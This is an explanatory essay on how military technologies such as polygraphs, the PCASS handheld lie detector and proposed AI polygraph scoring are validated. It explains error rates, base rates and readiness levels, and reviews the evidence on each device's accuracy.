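# Unproven technology in military decisions, and the testing AI should pass first

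## What it means for a technology to be proven

Armed forces have repeatedly relied on technologies whose accuracy nobody had established, from lie detectors to brain scans. They now use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets and advise commanders. What makers or users claim for any of these technologies can exceed its demonstrated reliability, meaning how well it has performed in tests that resemble its real use. A technology is proven for a given job when its demonstrated reliability is good enough for that job.

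The debate about such devices involves two claims. The factual claim is that armed forces tend to use technologies beyond their demonstrated reliability. The normative claim is that an AI system should pass stated tests before it plays a part in a decision. A person can accept either without the other. Someone might agree that armies have rushed devices into use but think the rush was worth it, because an enemy would not wait for testing to finish. And tests for AI might be a good idea even if no army had ever rushed a technology into use.

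For the claim of fact, Tennison and Moreno (2012), in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, describe a motive for deploying technology early. Science, they write, uses rigorous standards of validation, while national defence depends on the most promising solution that it can deploy, so new tools "could be deployed before sufficiently validated". This is an argument from incentives about what might happen, and only actual cases can show how often it has happened. For the claim about AI, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives a reason that is not specific to the military. Improving a system's capability does not automatically improve its reliability, so someone has to evaluate reliability separately. If that is right, a newer, more capable model's scores on capability tests do not show that it is reliable.

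Neither claim can get far until it is clear what "it works" means, and people use the phrase for at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "it works"

A company might sell a sensor as a detector of trucks that carry hidden artillery shells. The sensor sits on a mast beside a military checkpoint and produces a number for each truck that passes. If the number is above a set level, a red lamp lights.

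The soldiers drive one truck past the mast twenty times, and the lamp lights twenty times. A second crew gets the same result. The sensor works in the sense that it gives the same result when the test is repeated. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government that explains unusually carefully how to validate a test, calls this "reliability". "Repeatability" is less confusing, since demonstrated reliability covers much more. Repeatability is the easy part for a simple instrument, but it may not be for AI. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats as an open question whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) behaves the same way when run several times under identical conditions.

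Then somebody opens the sensor and finds that it measures how low a truck sits on its axles. Shells are heavy, so a truck full of shells lights the lamp. A truck full of cement also lights it, while a truck carrying four shells under a load of pillows does not. The sensor is perfectly repeatable but lacks validity, which means measuring what its users say it measures. To be valid, the sensor would have to detect shells and not merely weight, just as a polygraph would have to detect deception and not merely nervousness.

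The National Research Council distinguishes two kinds of validity. Criterion validity, or accuracy, is how well a test's results match the truth in trials. Construct validity is whether a sound theory explains why the test works, with evidence for each step. Trials alone can make a device seem more accurate than it is. The Council gives the example of an airport X-ray machine, which might do well in trials because nobody in them tried the tricks a real smuggler would use. A good theory of how materials show up in X-rays gives some confidence about tricks that nobody has tried yet. The axle gauge also has a theory, that shells make trucks heavy, but anyone who knows that theory can see how to beat the gauge.

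Suppose the maker now replaces the gauge with a sensor that does respond to shells. On the company's test range, with engineers at the controls and trucks passing one at a time at walking pace, it detects nearly all the shells. At the checkpoint, tired conscripts operate it at night, trucks come through nose to tail, and dust coats the housing. The crew has also raised the alarm threshold because the lamp annoyed them. Under these conditions, it misses half the shells. The physics is sound, but the sensor does not perform in the field with ordinary users.

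Suppose, finally, that the maker fixes all of that, and the sensor performs as well at the checkpoint as it did on the range. If the guards already search every truck by hand and find the shells, the sensor still improves no decision, even though it gives consistent answers and measures the right thing. The National Research Council calls what a test adds to investigators' existing methods its "incremental validity." It considers this important for deciding whether to use a test, but irrelevant to whether the test is valid.

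The sensor could even make things worse. If the guards stop searching trucks that fail to light the lamp, every shell the sensor misses gets through. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It matters a great deal for decision-support systems, software that sorts information, ranks options or recommends actions to a person who decides. Such software affects the outcome only through that person, so an accurate recommendation can still lead to a bad decision. Whether the machine works is a separate question from how large a part it should have in the decision.

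### Counting the errors

A detector can miss true cases or flag false ones, so it takes two numbers to describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, such as the share of trucks with shells that light the lamp. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, such as the share of trucks without shells that leave the lamp dark. Neither number means much alone. The National Research Council gives the example of a guesser who flags 80 percent of cases at random. The guesser catches 80 percent of the true cases but also wrongly flags 80 percent of the others.

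The two also trade off. If the crew lowers the alarm level, the same sensor catches more shells but also stops more cement. The right level depends on which mistake is worse, so the Council treats it as a policy choice rather than a fact about the instrument.

What the guard at the barrier wants to know is something else again: the lamp is red, so how likely is it that this truck has shells in it? That probability is the predictive value of the alarm. It depends on the sensor and also on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among those tested. In symbols:

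predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A sensor with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent each could be used to detect shells in trucks on two roads. Half the trucks carry shells on the first road, where an informant has warned of a smuggling convoy, compared with one in a hundred on the second.

| Per 1,000 trucks | Road with the convoy | Ordinary road |
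|---|---|---|
| Trucks with shells | 500 | 10 |
| Red lamp, shells aboard | 450 | 9 |
| Red lamp, no shells | 50 | 99 |
| Predictive value of a red lamp | 90% | about 8% |

With the same sensor and the same settings, eleven out of twelve alarms on the ordinary road are false. "Percent correct", the figure a brochure is most likely to give, does not show this, because the sensor is right about 900 trucks in 1,000 on both roads. On the ordinary road, a broken sensor that cleared every truck would score higher, at 99 percent.

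### Tests during development and tests in the field

Engineers separate two kinds of checking that ordinary speech runs together. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that it does the job for which people need it. If the contract for the checkpoint sensor says only that the lamp shall light for any truck above twelve tonnes, the axle gauge passes verification with full marks. It fails validation, because the army needed to find shells. (The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the current US instruction on field testing, defines the two words more narrowly, for computer models and simulations: verification compares a model with its developer's description, validation compares it with the real world.)

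Tests also come in two main kinds. A developmental test looks for faults and checks the design while the system is still being developed. Engineers may run it, and a failure is useful because there is still time to make changes. An operational test has typical users try the system in realistic conditions to show whether it works in the field. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines this as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users.

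The same statute creates a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and bars that official from any responsibility for developmental testing other than giving advice. The separation makes sense because people who have spent years repairing a design are poorly placed to judge whether it is finished.

In the 2024 instruction, the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions. An operational test at the checkpoint would therefore cover the conscripts, including their habits and fatigue, as well as the device. This kind of test comes closest to measuring whether a device improves decisions. But it would still miss that the sensor at the hand-searched checkpoint was redundant unless the testers compared units that had the sensor with units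 that did not.

Proving an AI system involves an added difficulty called distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test the system and the data it receives in use. A program that learned to recognise trucks from summer photographs may do badly in snow, and testing it on more summer photographs would not reveal the problem.

### What a technology readiness level records

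Defence officials often describe a new technology by its technology readiness level, or TRL, a number from 1 to 9. The scale was meant to help managers judge whether a component was developed enough to build into a larger system, but people can easily mistake a high TRL for a high mark for accuracy. NASA, the US space agency, developed the scale in the 1970s. The Pentagon formally adopted it in 2001, two years after Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that weapons programmes which relied on immature technology ran a greater risk of delays and cost overruns.

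According to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide*, technology readiness levels reflect the environment in which a technology has been tested. In the hardware scale of the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), level 4 means that basic components work together in a laboratory. Level 6 means that a prototype has worked in a "relevant environment", such as a realistic simulation, and level 7 means that a prototype has worked in an operational environment, such as an aircraft or a vehicle. Level 8 means that the finished system has passed its tests, typically developmental tests against the design specifications. Level 9 means that the actual system has been "proven through successful mission operations".

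The top level, TRL 9, describes a technology as "proven", and that rating is some evidence that it works. For hardware, the guidebook lists reports from operational tests as the evidence for level 9, and it warns assessors that one or a few demonstrations under the most favourable conditions are not enough. But the rating does not include an error rate. One sensor at level 9 could find 95 percent of shells while another at the same level finds 60 percent, if the buyer had asked for only 60. A reader would have to check the test reports to tell them apart. The Department of Defense says in the guidebook that TRLs "are not a measure of design validity", and GAO says that a readiness assessment does not judge whether a system will be able to meet its performance goals.

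The level also describes a particular component or piece of software, not the soldiers who will use it. The Pentagon had no equivalent scale for them until August 2025, when *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) announced that it was adopting one. An official called the lack of such a measure "a critical gap".

### Unproven and disproven

A device is unproven when no test has been good enough, and close enough to its real use, to settle how well it performs. It is disproven when it has failed such a test. Salesmen like to cite the lack of negative studies as evidence that a device works, and sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat a missing study as a bad result.

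A device is proven or unproven in a particular setting. The National Research Council notes that accuracy in trials is necessary but not enough to give confidence about kinds of people and situations that the trials left out. A sensor with an excellent record in the desert is unproven in the mountains, and a failure there would not invalidate its desert record. Testers have measured other devices and found them middling, such as the polygraph, which according to Tennison and Moreno beats chance without being reliable. The argument over those devices is about whether their known error rates are tolerable for a particular use.

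Suppose proper tests have shown that the checkpoint sensor's lamp lights for 30 percent of trucks, whatever they carry. On the ordinary road, where 10 of every 1,000 trucks carry shells, it will light for 3 of those 10 and for 297 of the other 990. Only 1 percent of the trucks that set off the lamp carry shells, the same share as among all trucks, so the guards learn nothing from it. The commander should act as if the sensor were not there, and has no reason to pay for more tests unless the design changes.

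If the sensor is merely unproven, a red lamp might mean a 1 percent chance of shells or a 60 percent chance, and nobody knows which. Ignoring it could be as much of a mistake as trusting it. The right response depends on how much harm an error would do. Opening a truck takes a few minutes, so an unproven alarm can justify it when the guards have time. If they also open some of the trucks that did not light the lamp, they begin to find out how good the sensor is. Firing on the truck is irreversible, so an unproven alarm cannot justify it. The commander also has a reason to test the sensor, because the result could change what the guards do.

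A serious objection from the field is that there is often no time for a test, and that a commander who refuses every unproven tool will sometimes lose people whom a good one would have saved. Official practice has leaned towards this view. Tennison and Moreno quote a passage on experimental medical treatments that describes the US government's tendency to defer to commanders' judgement in combat, even when a treatment is unproven. Urgency can be a reason to gamble on a device that might work, but it is no reason to keep using one that has failed a fair test.

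## Lie detection and the problem of rare targets

US agencies have used the polygraph for decades, and researchers have tested it enough to roughly estimate its error rates. It does better than guessing, but with those error rates it fails at one of its main jobs, finding a few spies among thousands of loyal employees.

### What a polygraph records

A polygraph charts a person's physical responses while they answer yes-or-no questions. According to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007), a report for the US Congress, rubber tubes around the chest and abdomen record breathing, two small metal plates on the fingers record sweating, and a cuff records blood pressure and heart rate. An examiner reads the charts and judges whether the person lied.

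Some people sweat more than others, so a strong reaction to a single question means little. Examiners usually deal with this by running a comparison-question test. A relevant question, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", concerns the matter under investigation. A comparison question, such as "Have you ever lied to someone who trusted you?", concerns a vaguer and lesser wrong. Few people can comfortably answer no to it. In theory, the comparison question bothers an innocent person more, while the relevant question bothers a guilty person more.

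In a common method of scoring by hand, the examiner compares the reactions to each relevant question and a comparison question, and gives the pair a score from −3 to +3 for each sensor. The score is negative if the relevant question drew the stronger reaction and positive if the comparison question did. The examiner repeats the questions several times and adds up the scores. A total well below zero counts as deceptive, a total well above zero counts as truthful, and anything in between is inconclusive. As with the checkpoint sensor's alarm level, moving the cut-offs to miss fewer liars leads to more false accusations, and the reverse is also true.

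Guilt and fear can produce the same polygraph chart. An innocent officer may react to the relevant question because she knows that a failed test could end her career. The National Research Council lists fear of being judged deceptive and anxiety about the test among the causes of such reactions. It also cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe them guilty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, David Lykken, a psychologist who spent much of his career on the polygraph, held that no set of bodily responses corresponds uniquely to deception. The Council found that researchers had never developed and tested a theory of what produces the reactions, so the polygraph lacks construct validity.

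A liar can also try to beat the scoring method by reacting more strongly to the comparison questions. Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l’IA* mentions a claim that a tack hidden in a shoe is enough. The Council said more cautiously that some of these countermeasures apparently work in some laboratory conditions, but it did not know whether they would fool an examiner trained to look for them.

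### What the 2003 review found

In 1998, intelligence suggested that China had stolen secrets from the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The Energy Department, which runs the laboratories, started polygraph screening of employees the next year, and many of its scientists objected. The department then paid for the Council's review.

The Council's committee used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. All 57 concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four also asked the general kind of question used in screening. The committee found only one relevant field study on screening job applicants, and it was flawed. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that the main US science funders normally require.

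The committee thought that these studies almost certainly made the polygraph look better than it is. Laboratory volunteers have little to lose, and their tests are more uniform than those in real investigations. In field studies, it is hard to know who lied. A researcher might count a case as solved only when somebody confesses. Examiners press people who fail the test, and some of the guilty ones confess. A liar who passes doesn't confess, so the study never counts the test's mistake.

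Even so, the committee concluded that tests about specific incidents can distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". That finding applied to people like those in the studies, who had no training in countermeasures.

Screening is harder because there is no specific incident to ask about. An examiner might ask, "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" A physicist who once said a little too much about work at dinner may not know whether the true answer is yes, and the examiner doesn't know either. With job applicants, the agency also has to guess from past conduct, such as drug use, whether they will spy in the future. The committee judged the polygraph's accuracy "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening".

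### Ten spies among ten thousand

That verdict is based as much on arithmetic as on physiology. The Council imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered better than anyone could expect in the field. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar's charts look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller's, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The Council then calculated the results at two thresholds.

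| Of 10,000 employees | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal staff who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal staff who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% (1 in 201) | 4.9% (about 1 in 21) |

The formula for predictive value gives the same answer. At the first threshold, the sensitivity is 0.80, the specificity is 0.84 and the base rate is 0.001:

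predictive value = (0.80 × 0.001) ÷ [0.80 × 0.001 + (1 − 0.84) × (1 − 0.001)] ≈ 0.005

The second threshold classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly but clears eight of the ten spies.

Rewriting the formula in odds makes it easier to see what is going wrong:

odds of guilt after a failed test = odds before the test × [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

At the first threshold, a failed test multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.80 ÷ 0.16, or 5. If half the suspects a detective tests are guilty, the odds go from 1:1 to 5:1, and 83 percent of those who fail are guilty. For an employee of the imaginary agency, the odds go from 1:999 to 5:999, so one who fails is still almost certainly innocent. The multiplier would have to be about 1,000 for a failed test to mean an even chance of guilt. A test that caught eight spies could then wrongly fail only eight loyal employees, instead of 1,598.

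In its chapter on uses of the polygraph, the National Research Council warned against taking the exact figures literally, because they assume a simple statistical model of how sensitivity trades off against specificity. It expected the orders of magnitude to hold under any credible model. The base rate is also a guess. The Council thought that leaks of classified information, including "pillow talk", were probably far more common than espionage, so a positive result on a test for leaks would more likely be correct. For the most serious threats, it put the share of culprits at far less than 1 percent.

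Doctors also screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up. The Council therefore advised any agency that does screen to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, and never as grounds for action against an employee.

### The examiners' case and later reviews

The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, disputes the low estimate of accuracy. Cumming reports that it cites 80 research projects since 1980, which it says show accuracy of 80 to 98 percent. It concedes that most of them studied specific incidents, and it blames the scarcity of screening studies on a lack of funding. It also argues that mock crimes cannot reproduce real conditions. The association sees no reason to expect screening to be much less accurate than specific-incident testing,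 since both use the same sensors and perhaps the same psychology.

The last step is the weakest. The sensors may be the same, but the question is vaguer, and the one field study of real screening that the Council found fits the expectation of lower accuracy. Even at the association's best figure, with 98 percent of liars caught and 98 percent of truth-tellers cleared, the polygraph would flag about 10 spies and 200 loyal employees in the Council's agency, so about 19 in 20 failed tests would be wrong. The dispute over accuracy therefore matters much less to an agency looking for one spy in a thousand than to a detective with two suspects.

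More recently, the association has claimed an accuracy of 80 to 94 percent, according to Clubic. Clubic calculates that such rates could lead to false accusations against tens of thousands of the Defense Department's 2.8 million staff. That estimate may be too low, because an error rate of 6 percent would produce about 168,000 false accusations if everyone took one test.

Later reviewers have mostly agreed with the Council. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) reported that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found that the polygraph did well above chance on specific incidents but was not useful for screening. In Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, a former CIA officer who took about a dozen polygraph tests writes that the Council's review, a 2004 review by the American Psychological Association and a 2019 assessment all concluded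 that the polygraph rests more on theatre than on fact. That is harsher than the Council's own finding of real but limited accuracy in specific cases. The Council also allowed that screening may deter wrongdoing and prompt confessions, effects that do not depend on accuracy.

### What the Energy Department changed

The Energy Department's programme had grown quickly before the review. It began in March 1999 with about 800 people. Later that year, Congress told the department to cover 13,000, and it widened the programme again in 2000, although the energy secretary had said that 800 was enough. By 2003, the rules could have applied to well over 20,000 people.

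Congress had ordered the department to take the Council's findings into account, but in April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham at first chose to keep screening. He argued that the department already used a failed test only to trigger an investigation, as the Council advised. His reading was selective, since the Council had also said the test was not accurate enough to rely on for screening. Senator Jeff Bingaman warned that trusting such an inaccurate technique could create false confidence, which he thought might be the real danger to national security.

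The department reduced its screening in stages. In September 2003, its deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told the Senate that he had recommended mandatory screening only for people with regular access to the most sensitive information, about 4,500 people. The final rule, in October 2006, went further and limited screening to cases with a specific cause. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007.

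"Specific cause" was a broad term, however. According to Cumming, one cause was that an employee might have a secret relationship with a foreign power, but another was that the department had picked the employee for a random check. The rule also kept evaluations every five years for people in certain high-risk positions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*. The chance that someone who fails the test is guilty depends greatly on the cause. If evidence of a secret relationship already puts the chance of guilt at 10 percent, a failed test that multiplies the odds by 5 raises it to 36 percent. Random selection doesn't change the base rate, so a failed random test is as weak as before. The rule did at least stop managers from denying access based on the test result alone.

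Other parts of the government continued polygraph screening. The Pentagon's training centre for examiners oversees 30 federal polygraph programmes, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for security clearances.

### The Pentagon's search for leakers

In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's chief of staff announced a leak investigation that could include polygraph tests of Pentagon personnel, according to CBS News' *Pentagon announces investigation into leaks that could include lie detector tests*. The Department of Homeland Security was already polygraphing its own employees to investigate leaks.

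In a larger round in August 2026, during the war with Iran, investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which helps the most senior US commanders plan operations. Swan, Entous and Haberman report in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that the investigators asked them about leaks on depleted munitions stocks and whether they had disclosed classified information to the press. The Joint Staff has some 1,500 to 2,000 members, according to NDTV Profit's *Iran War Leaker Hunt*, and its chairman was reportedly not tested. Donald Guter, a retired rear admiral, said he had "never seen polygraphs employed this broadly or at this seniority level".

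A leak inquiry is a better use of the polygraph than a general search for spies. Examiners can ask about particular news stories, and the list of people who knew the facts may be short. But most people who fail may still be innocent. If one of the 50 were a leaker and the test performed as well as in the Council's example, about eight innocent people would fail, and anyone who failed would have a 9 percent chance of being the leaker. With five leakers among the 50, the chance would be 36 percent. Investigators do not know how many leakers there are, so they cannot tell which figure applies.

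In 1998, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, citing the lack of consensus that it is reliable. People who need a security clearance have less protection. The former CIA officer writes in Hindustan Times that agencies have halted clearances because an examiner saw elevated reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even when nobody had documented any disqualifying conduct.

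### Scoring by AI

The Pentagon now wants software to do part of the examiner's work. The DCSA's programme, called Polygraph Next or Polygraph+, would combine contactless sensors with machine-learning programs that score the results. Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector* reports a request for $6.42 million for fiscal 2027 and about $30.3 million through 2031. Congress had not approved the request when Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) described the plan on 25 September. The system is meant to vet prospective employees and detect insider threats, the uses where low base rates do the most harm.

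The programme's scope has become less clear. In July 2026, a Pentagon official was still praising AI analysis of sentiment and deception as "a force multiplier for our human investigators". By early October, the DCSA had told reporters that its active research used no generative AI, no large language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) and no analysis of voices or facial expressions. Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) notes that the agency did not address other AI models, which researchers had been developing to find "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language. The budget documents still include AI scoring algorithms, decision aids and thermal cameras to detect changes in blood flow. JASON had examined thermal imaging and other newer sensors, and found that most were unproven for detecting deception and none were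 mature.

It is reasonable to try software, because two examiners can score the same chart differently, while a fixed program can apply the same rule every time. A program could also use more of the recording than a person does. The Council saw this potential in 2003 but found that nobody had yet realised it in research or in practice. It also expected only modest gains from better interpretation, because the bodily signals are ambiguous. No scoring rule can distinguish a frightened innocent person from a frightened spy if both produce the same readings.

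AI analysis of speech, voices and faces has done worse. According to research reported by Military Times, it has about a 50:50 chance of identifying a lie. David Markowitz, who studies AI and human communication at Michigan State University, told the paper he had seen no evidence of reliable cues to deception, whether the judge was a person or a machine. One Pentagon slide set a goal of 75 percent accuracy in interpreting an interviewee's feelings, which a program could meet without detecting any lies.

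Developers also need examples of lies and truths to train the program, and both obvious sources have serious faults. The Pentagon official said that the models had learned mainly from laboratory studies with volunteers. Researchers in such studies know who lied, but a volunteer telling a harmless lie is a poor substitute for an officer whose career is at risk, so distribution shift is likely. Records of real polygraph tests cover the right people and stakes, but usually nobody knows who was lying. Kyri Kotsoglou, a legal scholar, argues in Clubic that AI may find new patterns in the body's signals, but that without knowing who lied, nobody can show that the patterns indicate lies. A program trained on examiners' past verdicts would learn to imitate the examiners, including their mistakes.

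In 2006, the US National Science Foundation and the White House science office told Congress that data on actual security compromises would be exceptionally useful for testing new methods. Such data would provide the missing ground truth, but there would be very little of it. At the Council's base rate, even 10,000 real screening records would include only ten spies, and any spy not yet caught would count as truthful.

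## Can an inaccurate device still be useful?

Some defenders of lie detectors do not rest their case on accuracy. A spy who expects the machine to catch him may confess before anyone has read the chart, or may never apply for the job. In full, the argument runs:

1. People who face the device believe that it works.
2. Because they believe it, some confess and others stay away.
3. These gains are worth more than the harm from wrong results.
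4. So the device does not need to be accurate.

Some laboratory evidence supports the idea that belief alone can produce admissions. Since the 1970s, psychologists have wired volunteers to a fake lie detector, a method called the bogus pipeline, and the volunteers tend to admit to more than people who only fill in a questionnaire. But the experimenters know the machine is fake, and nobody is arrested because of its readings. Armies and police forces have tried the idea under harder conditions, using a handheld lie detector with some accuracy and bomb detectors with none.

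### A lie detector for soldiers

In April 2008, the US Army was shipping a handheld lie detector called the Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System, or PCASS, to Afghanistan, according to TechCentral.ie's *US ships lie detectors to Afghanistan* (2008). Soldiers were to use it to screen local police officers, interpreters and allied forces before letting them onto US bases, and to narrow the list of suspects after a roadside bombing, according to *Accuracy questioned in military's hand-held lie detectors*, in which the journalists' association IRE summarized an MSNBC investigation. Army Technology reported that the army had bought 94 of the devices at $7,500 each. No American staff would have to take the test, and its result was not supposed to be the only evidence for a decision, according to TechTaxi's *One small problem, they don't work very well* (2008).

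PCASS has two sensors, both on one hand, and lacks the breathing tubes and blood-pressure cuff of a full polygraph. Electrodes on two fingertips measure the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweat. A clip on the finger between them shines light into the skin to track changes in blood flow. The operator types the questions into a pocket computer, reads them aloud and taps the screen as each one starts, so the program can match reactions to questions.

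Battelle's *Efficacy of Prototype Credibility Assessment Technologies* (2007) describes a test in which examiners asked eight questions, one every 25 seconds, and went through the list three times. Two questions concerned a theft, three were comparison questions of the kind used with the polygraph, and three were neutral or introductory.

An algorithm then judges the charts in place of an examiner. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed it, and *The Preliminary Credibility Assessment System Embedded Algorithm Description and Validation Results*, by Harris and McQuarrie, documents it. The algorithm combines the sweat and blood-flow reactions to the questions, gives them different weights and makes a statistical decision. The screen turns red for deceptive, green for truthful or yellow for no opinion. After a yellow, the operator repeats the test once. The designers aimed to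 minimise false negatives, meaning liars who get a green light, according to *Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System (PCASS)* (2022), a summary by a polygraph trade body's Quality Control Committee.

### Where the yellow results went

*Validation Studies for the Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System (PCASS)* (Senter, Waller and Krapohl, 2006) reports a series of studies that the Pentagon's own polygraph institute ran to evaluate the device. Donald Krapohl, who also headed the PCASS project, later told reporters that testing at Fort Jackson, the institute's base, had produced a success rate of 80 percent, excluding inconclusive results.

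The institute, renamed the Defense Academy for Credibility Assessment, then paid Battelle, a research contractor, for a study. Battelle recruited volunteers through newspaper advertisements around Columbus, Ohio. Tape-recorded instructions told about half of them to trick a receptionist into leaving her office and to steal a ring from her desk. The others learned only that somebody had stolen a ring. All the volunteers expected a $50 bonus if they passed. The examiners, who had one week of training on the device, did not know who had taken the ring. Of 278 people with appointments, 147 did not turn up and 41 failed to complete the scenario. In the end, 71 people received a result.

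| | Red | Yellow | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stole the ring | 33 | 2 | 1 | 36 |
| Did not steal it | 4 | 8 | 23 | 35 |

PCASS classified 56 of the 71 correctly, or 78.9 percent. Without the ten yellow (inconclusive) results, it classified 56 of 61 correctly, or 91.8 percent. Battelle gave both figures. The Defense Academy for Credibility Assessment's briefing *Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System (PCASS)* (2008) gave only the second kind of figure, "80% - 92% accurate, excluding inconclusives". Army Technology's report mentioned the exclusion for the 80 percent but not for the 92 percent, though it applies to both.

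Polygraph researchers had long reported accuracy this way. In *Test and Retest Accuracy of a Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Test*, Yankee and Grimsley (2000) tested 72 people with a standard polygraph procedure and found an even wider gap between their two figures.

| Study | Correct, of everyone tested | Inconclusive | Correct, leaving out inconclusives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battelle, PCASS | 79% | 14% | 92% |
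| Five PCASS laboratory studies combined, from the Quality Control Committee | about 62% | about 23% | 80% |
| Yankee and Grimsley, polygraph, first test | 67% | about 29% | 94% |

(The 62 and 29 percent follow from the other figures in their rows.)

Leaving out inconclusive results can be reasonable, because a yellow light that only sends someone to a proper polygraph examiner is not yet a mistake. But the higher accuracy figure then covers only the people who got a conclusive result. A device that showed yellow for 98 people out of 100 and sorted the other two correctly could be described as 100 percent accurate.

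In Battelle's study, the yellow results also went mainly to innocent volunteers, eight of them compared with two thieves. Only 66 percent of the truthful volunteers got a green light, or 85 percent if yellow results are excluded. The 66 percent is the relevant figure for an interpreter waiting at the gate, because a yellow light leaves him under suspicion. A buyer needs to know how many liars and how many truthful people got each colour, which no single percentage can show.

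Battelle wrote that it had tested enough people for its results to represent "the sampled population". That population was native English speakers living near Columbus who had never taken a polygraph. The results are much weaker evidence of how well the device works on an Afghan police recruit who answers through an interpreter and could lose his job or be arrested.

### Better than a soldier's instinct?

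Krapohl defended using PCASS even if it was only 60 percent accurate. TechTaxi reported that he called it "quite untenable" to drop the device for that reason and return to a current approach "which has less accuracy". Unlike the argument about belief, this one depends on accuracy, but PCASS only has to improve on what soldiers already do.

That is the right comparison for a commander to make, but without a measured error rate for the existing approach, the claim that PCASS does better is a guess. An accuracy of 60 percent is also very weak. If PCASS gave red lights to 60 percent of liars and 40 percent of truthful people, a red light would raise the probability that someone was lying from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. That is a small gain for a test that takes about 45 minutes, including the interview.

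The device looks more useful under Battelle's error rates. If 10 of 1,000 local employees were insurgents, about 9 of the insurgents would get a red light, but so would 113 loyal employees, so a red light would still usually be wrong. Another 226 loyal employees would get a yellow light. But about 650 people would get a green light, probably with no insurgent among them, and screeners could concentrate on the rest. The device's backers intended this kind of sorting, with a full polygraph for those it did not clear.

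The scheme depends on green lights being trustworthy, and the evidence that they are is thin. It consists of one experiment in Ohio, in which only one of 36 thieves got a green light. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2008) reported that the army warned users that anyone taught a few simple techniques could deceive the device. It added that most suspects would not be highly trained. That is probably true, but the infiltrators an army most needs to stop are also the most likely to have been trained.

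In Battelle's study, 16 of the thieves said they had tried to beat the test, and 15 of them still got a red light. Most had only tried to stay calm or control their breathing, and Battelle warned against drawing any substantive conclusion. One woman, who had done more research, tensed her stomach, flexed her legs and moved her toes without the examiner noticing. The device returned "Not Enough Data", so Battelle left her out of the accuracy figures.

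A trial in Iraq showed how hard it is to learn anything from red lights in the field. The US Army's *Evaluation of the Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System (PCASS)* (2007), a memo from the Camp Cropper prison in Baghdad, reports tests on 72 Iraqi prison officers and interpreters, all of whom the camp's screeners had already cleared. PCASS gave a red light to 20 of the 46 officers and 7 of the 26 interpreters.

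At the error rate it had in Ohio, PCASS would have produced 27 red lights only if nearly a third of these people were lying. That is possible, since the memo reported that people with militia and insurgent ties had passed the old screening. PCASS may also have wrongly flagged innocent people far more often than it did in Ohio. The memo called the device an apparently "invaluable tool" before anyone had found out which explanation was right.

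The screeners planned to question everyone with a red light again and keep track of the results. That would have been a start, but it would have missed any insurgents who got a green light, just as polygraph studies based on confessions miss the liars who pass.

Live Science's *Soldiers Get Portable Lie Detectors* quotes Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who led the National Research Council's review of the polygraph. He objected to sending PCASS to war zones "without serious scientific assessment" and for use by untrained staff, and called this "a mockery of what we advocated in our report". "Without" is a little strong, because Battelle had run a competent experiment. But in that experiment half the volunteers were guilty of a known theft, while the army wanted to screen thousands of people for unknown loyalties. Krapohl chose a sensible standard, and Fienberg was right that nobody had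 shown PCASS met it.

### Does belief keep infiltrators away?

The Camp Cropper memo also predicted that people with militia or insurgent ties would be less likely to apply once word of the device spread, a benefit that would not depend on the readings.

That assumes they would believe the device works. After the test in Ohio, Battelle asked its volunteers whether they could beat the device if they wanted to. Of those who had stolen the ring, 61 percent said yes, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. These volunteers were Americans with $50 at stake, and an Afghan recruit might be more frightened. Still, the people with something to hide had less faith in the device, which is a problem for an argument that depends on their believing in it.

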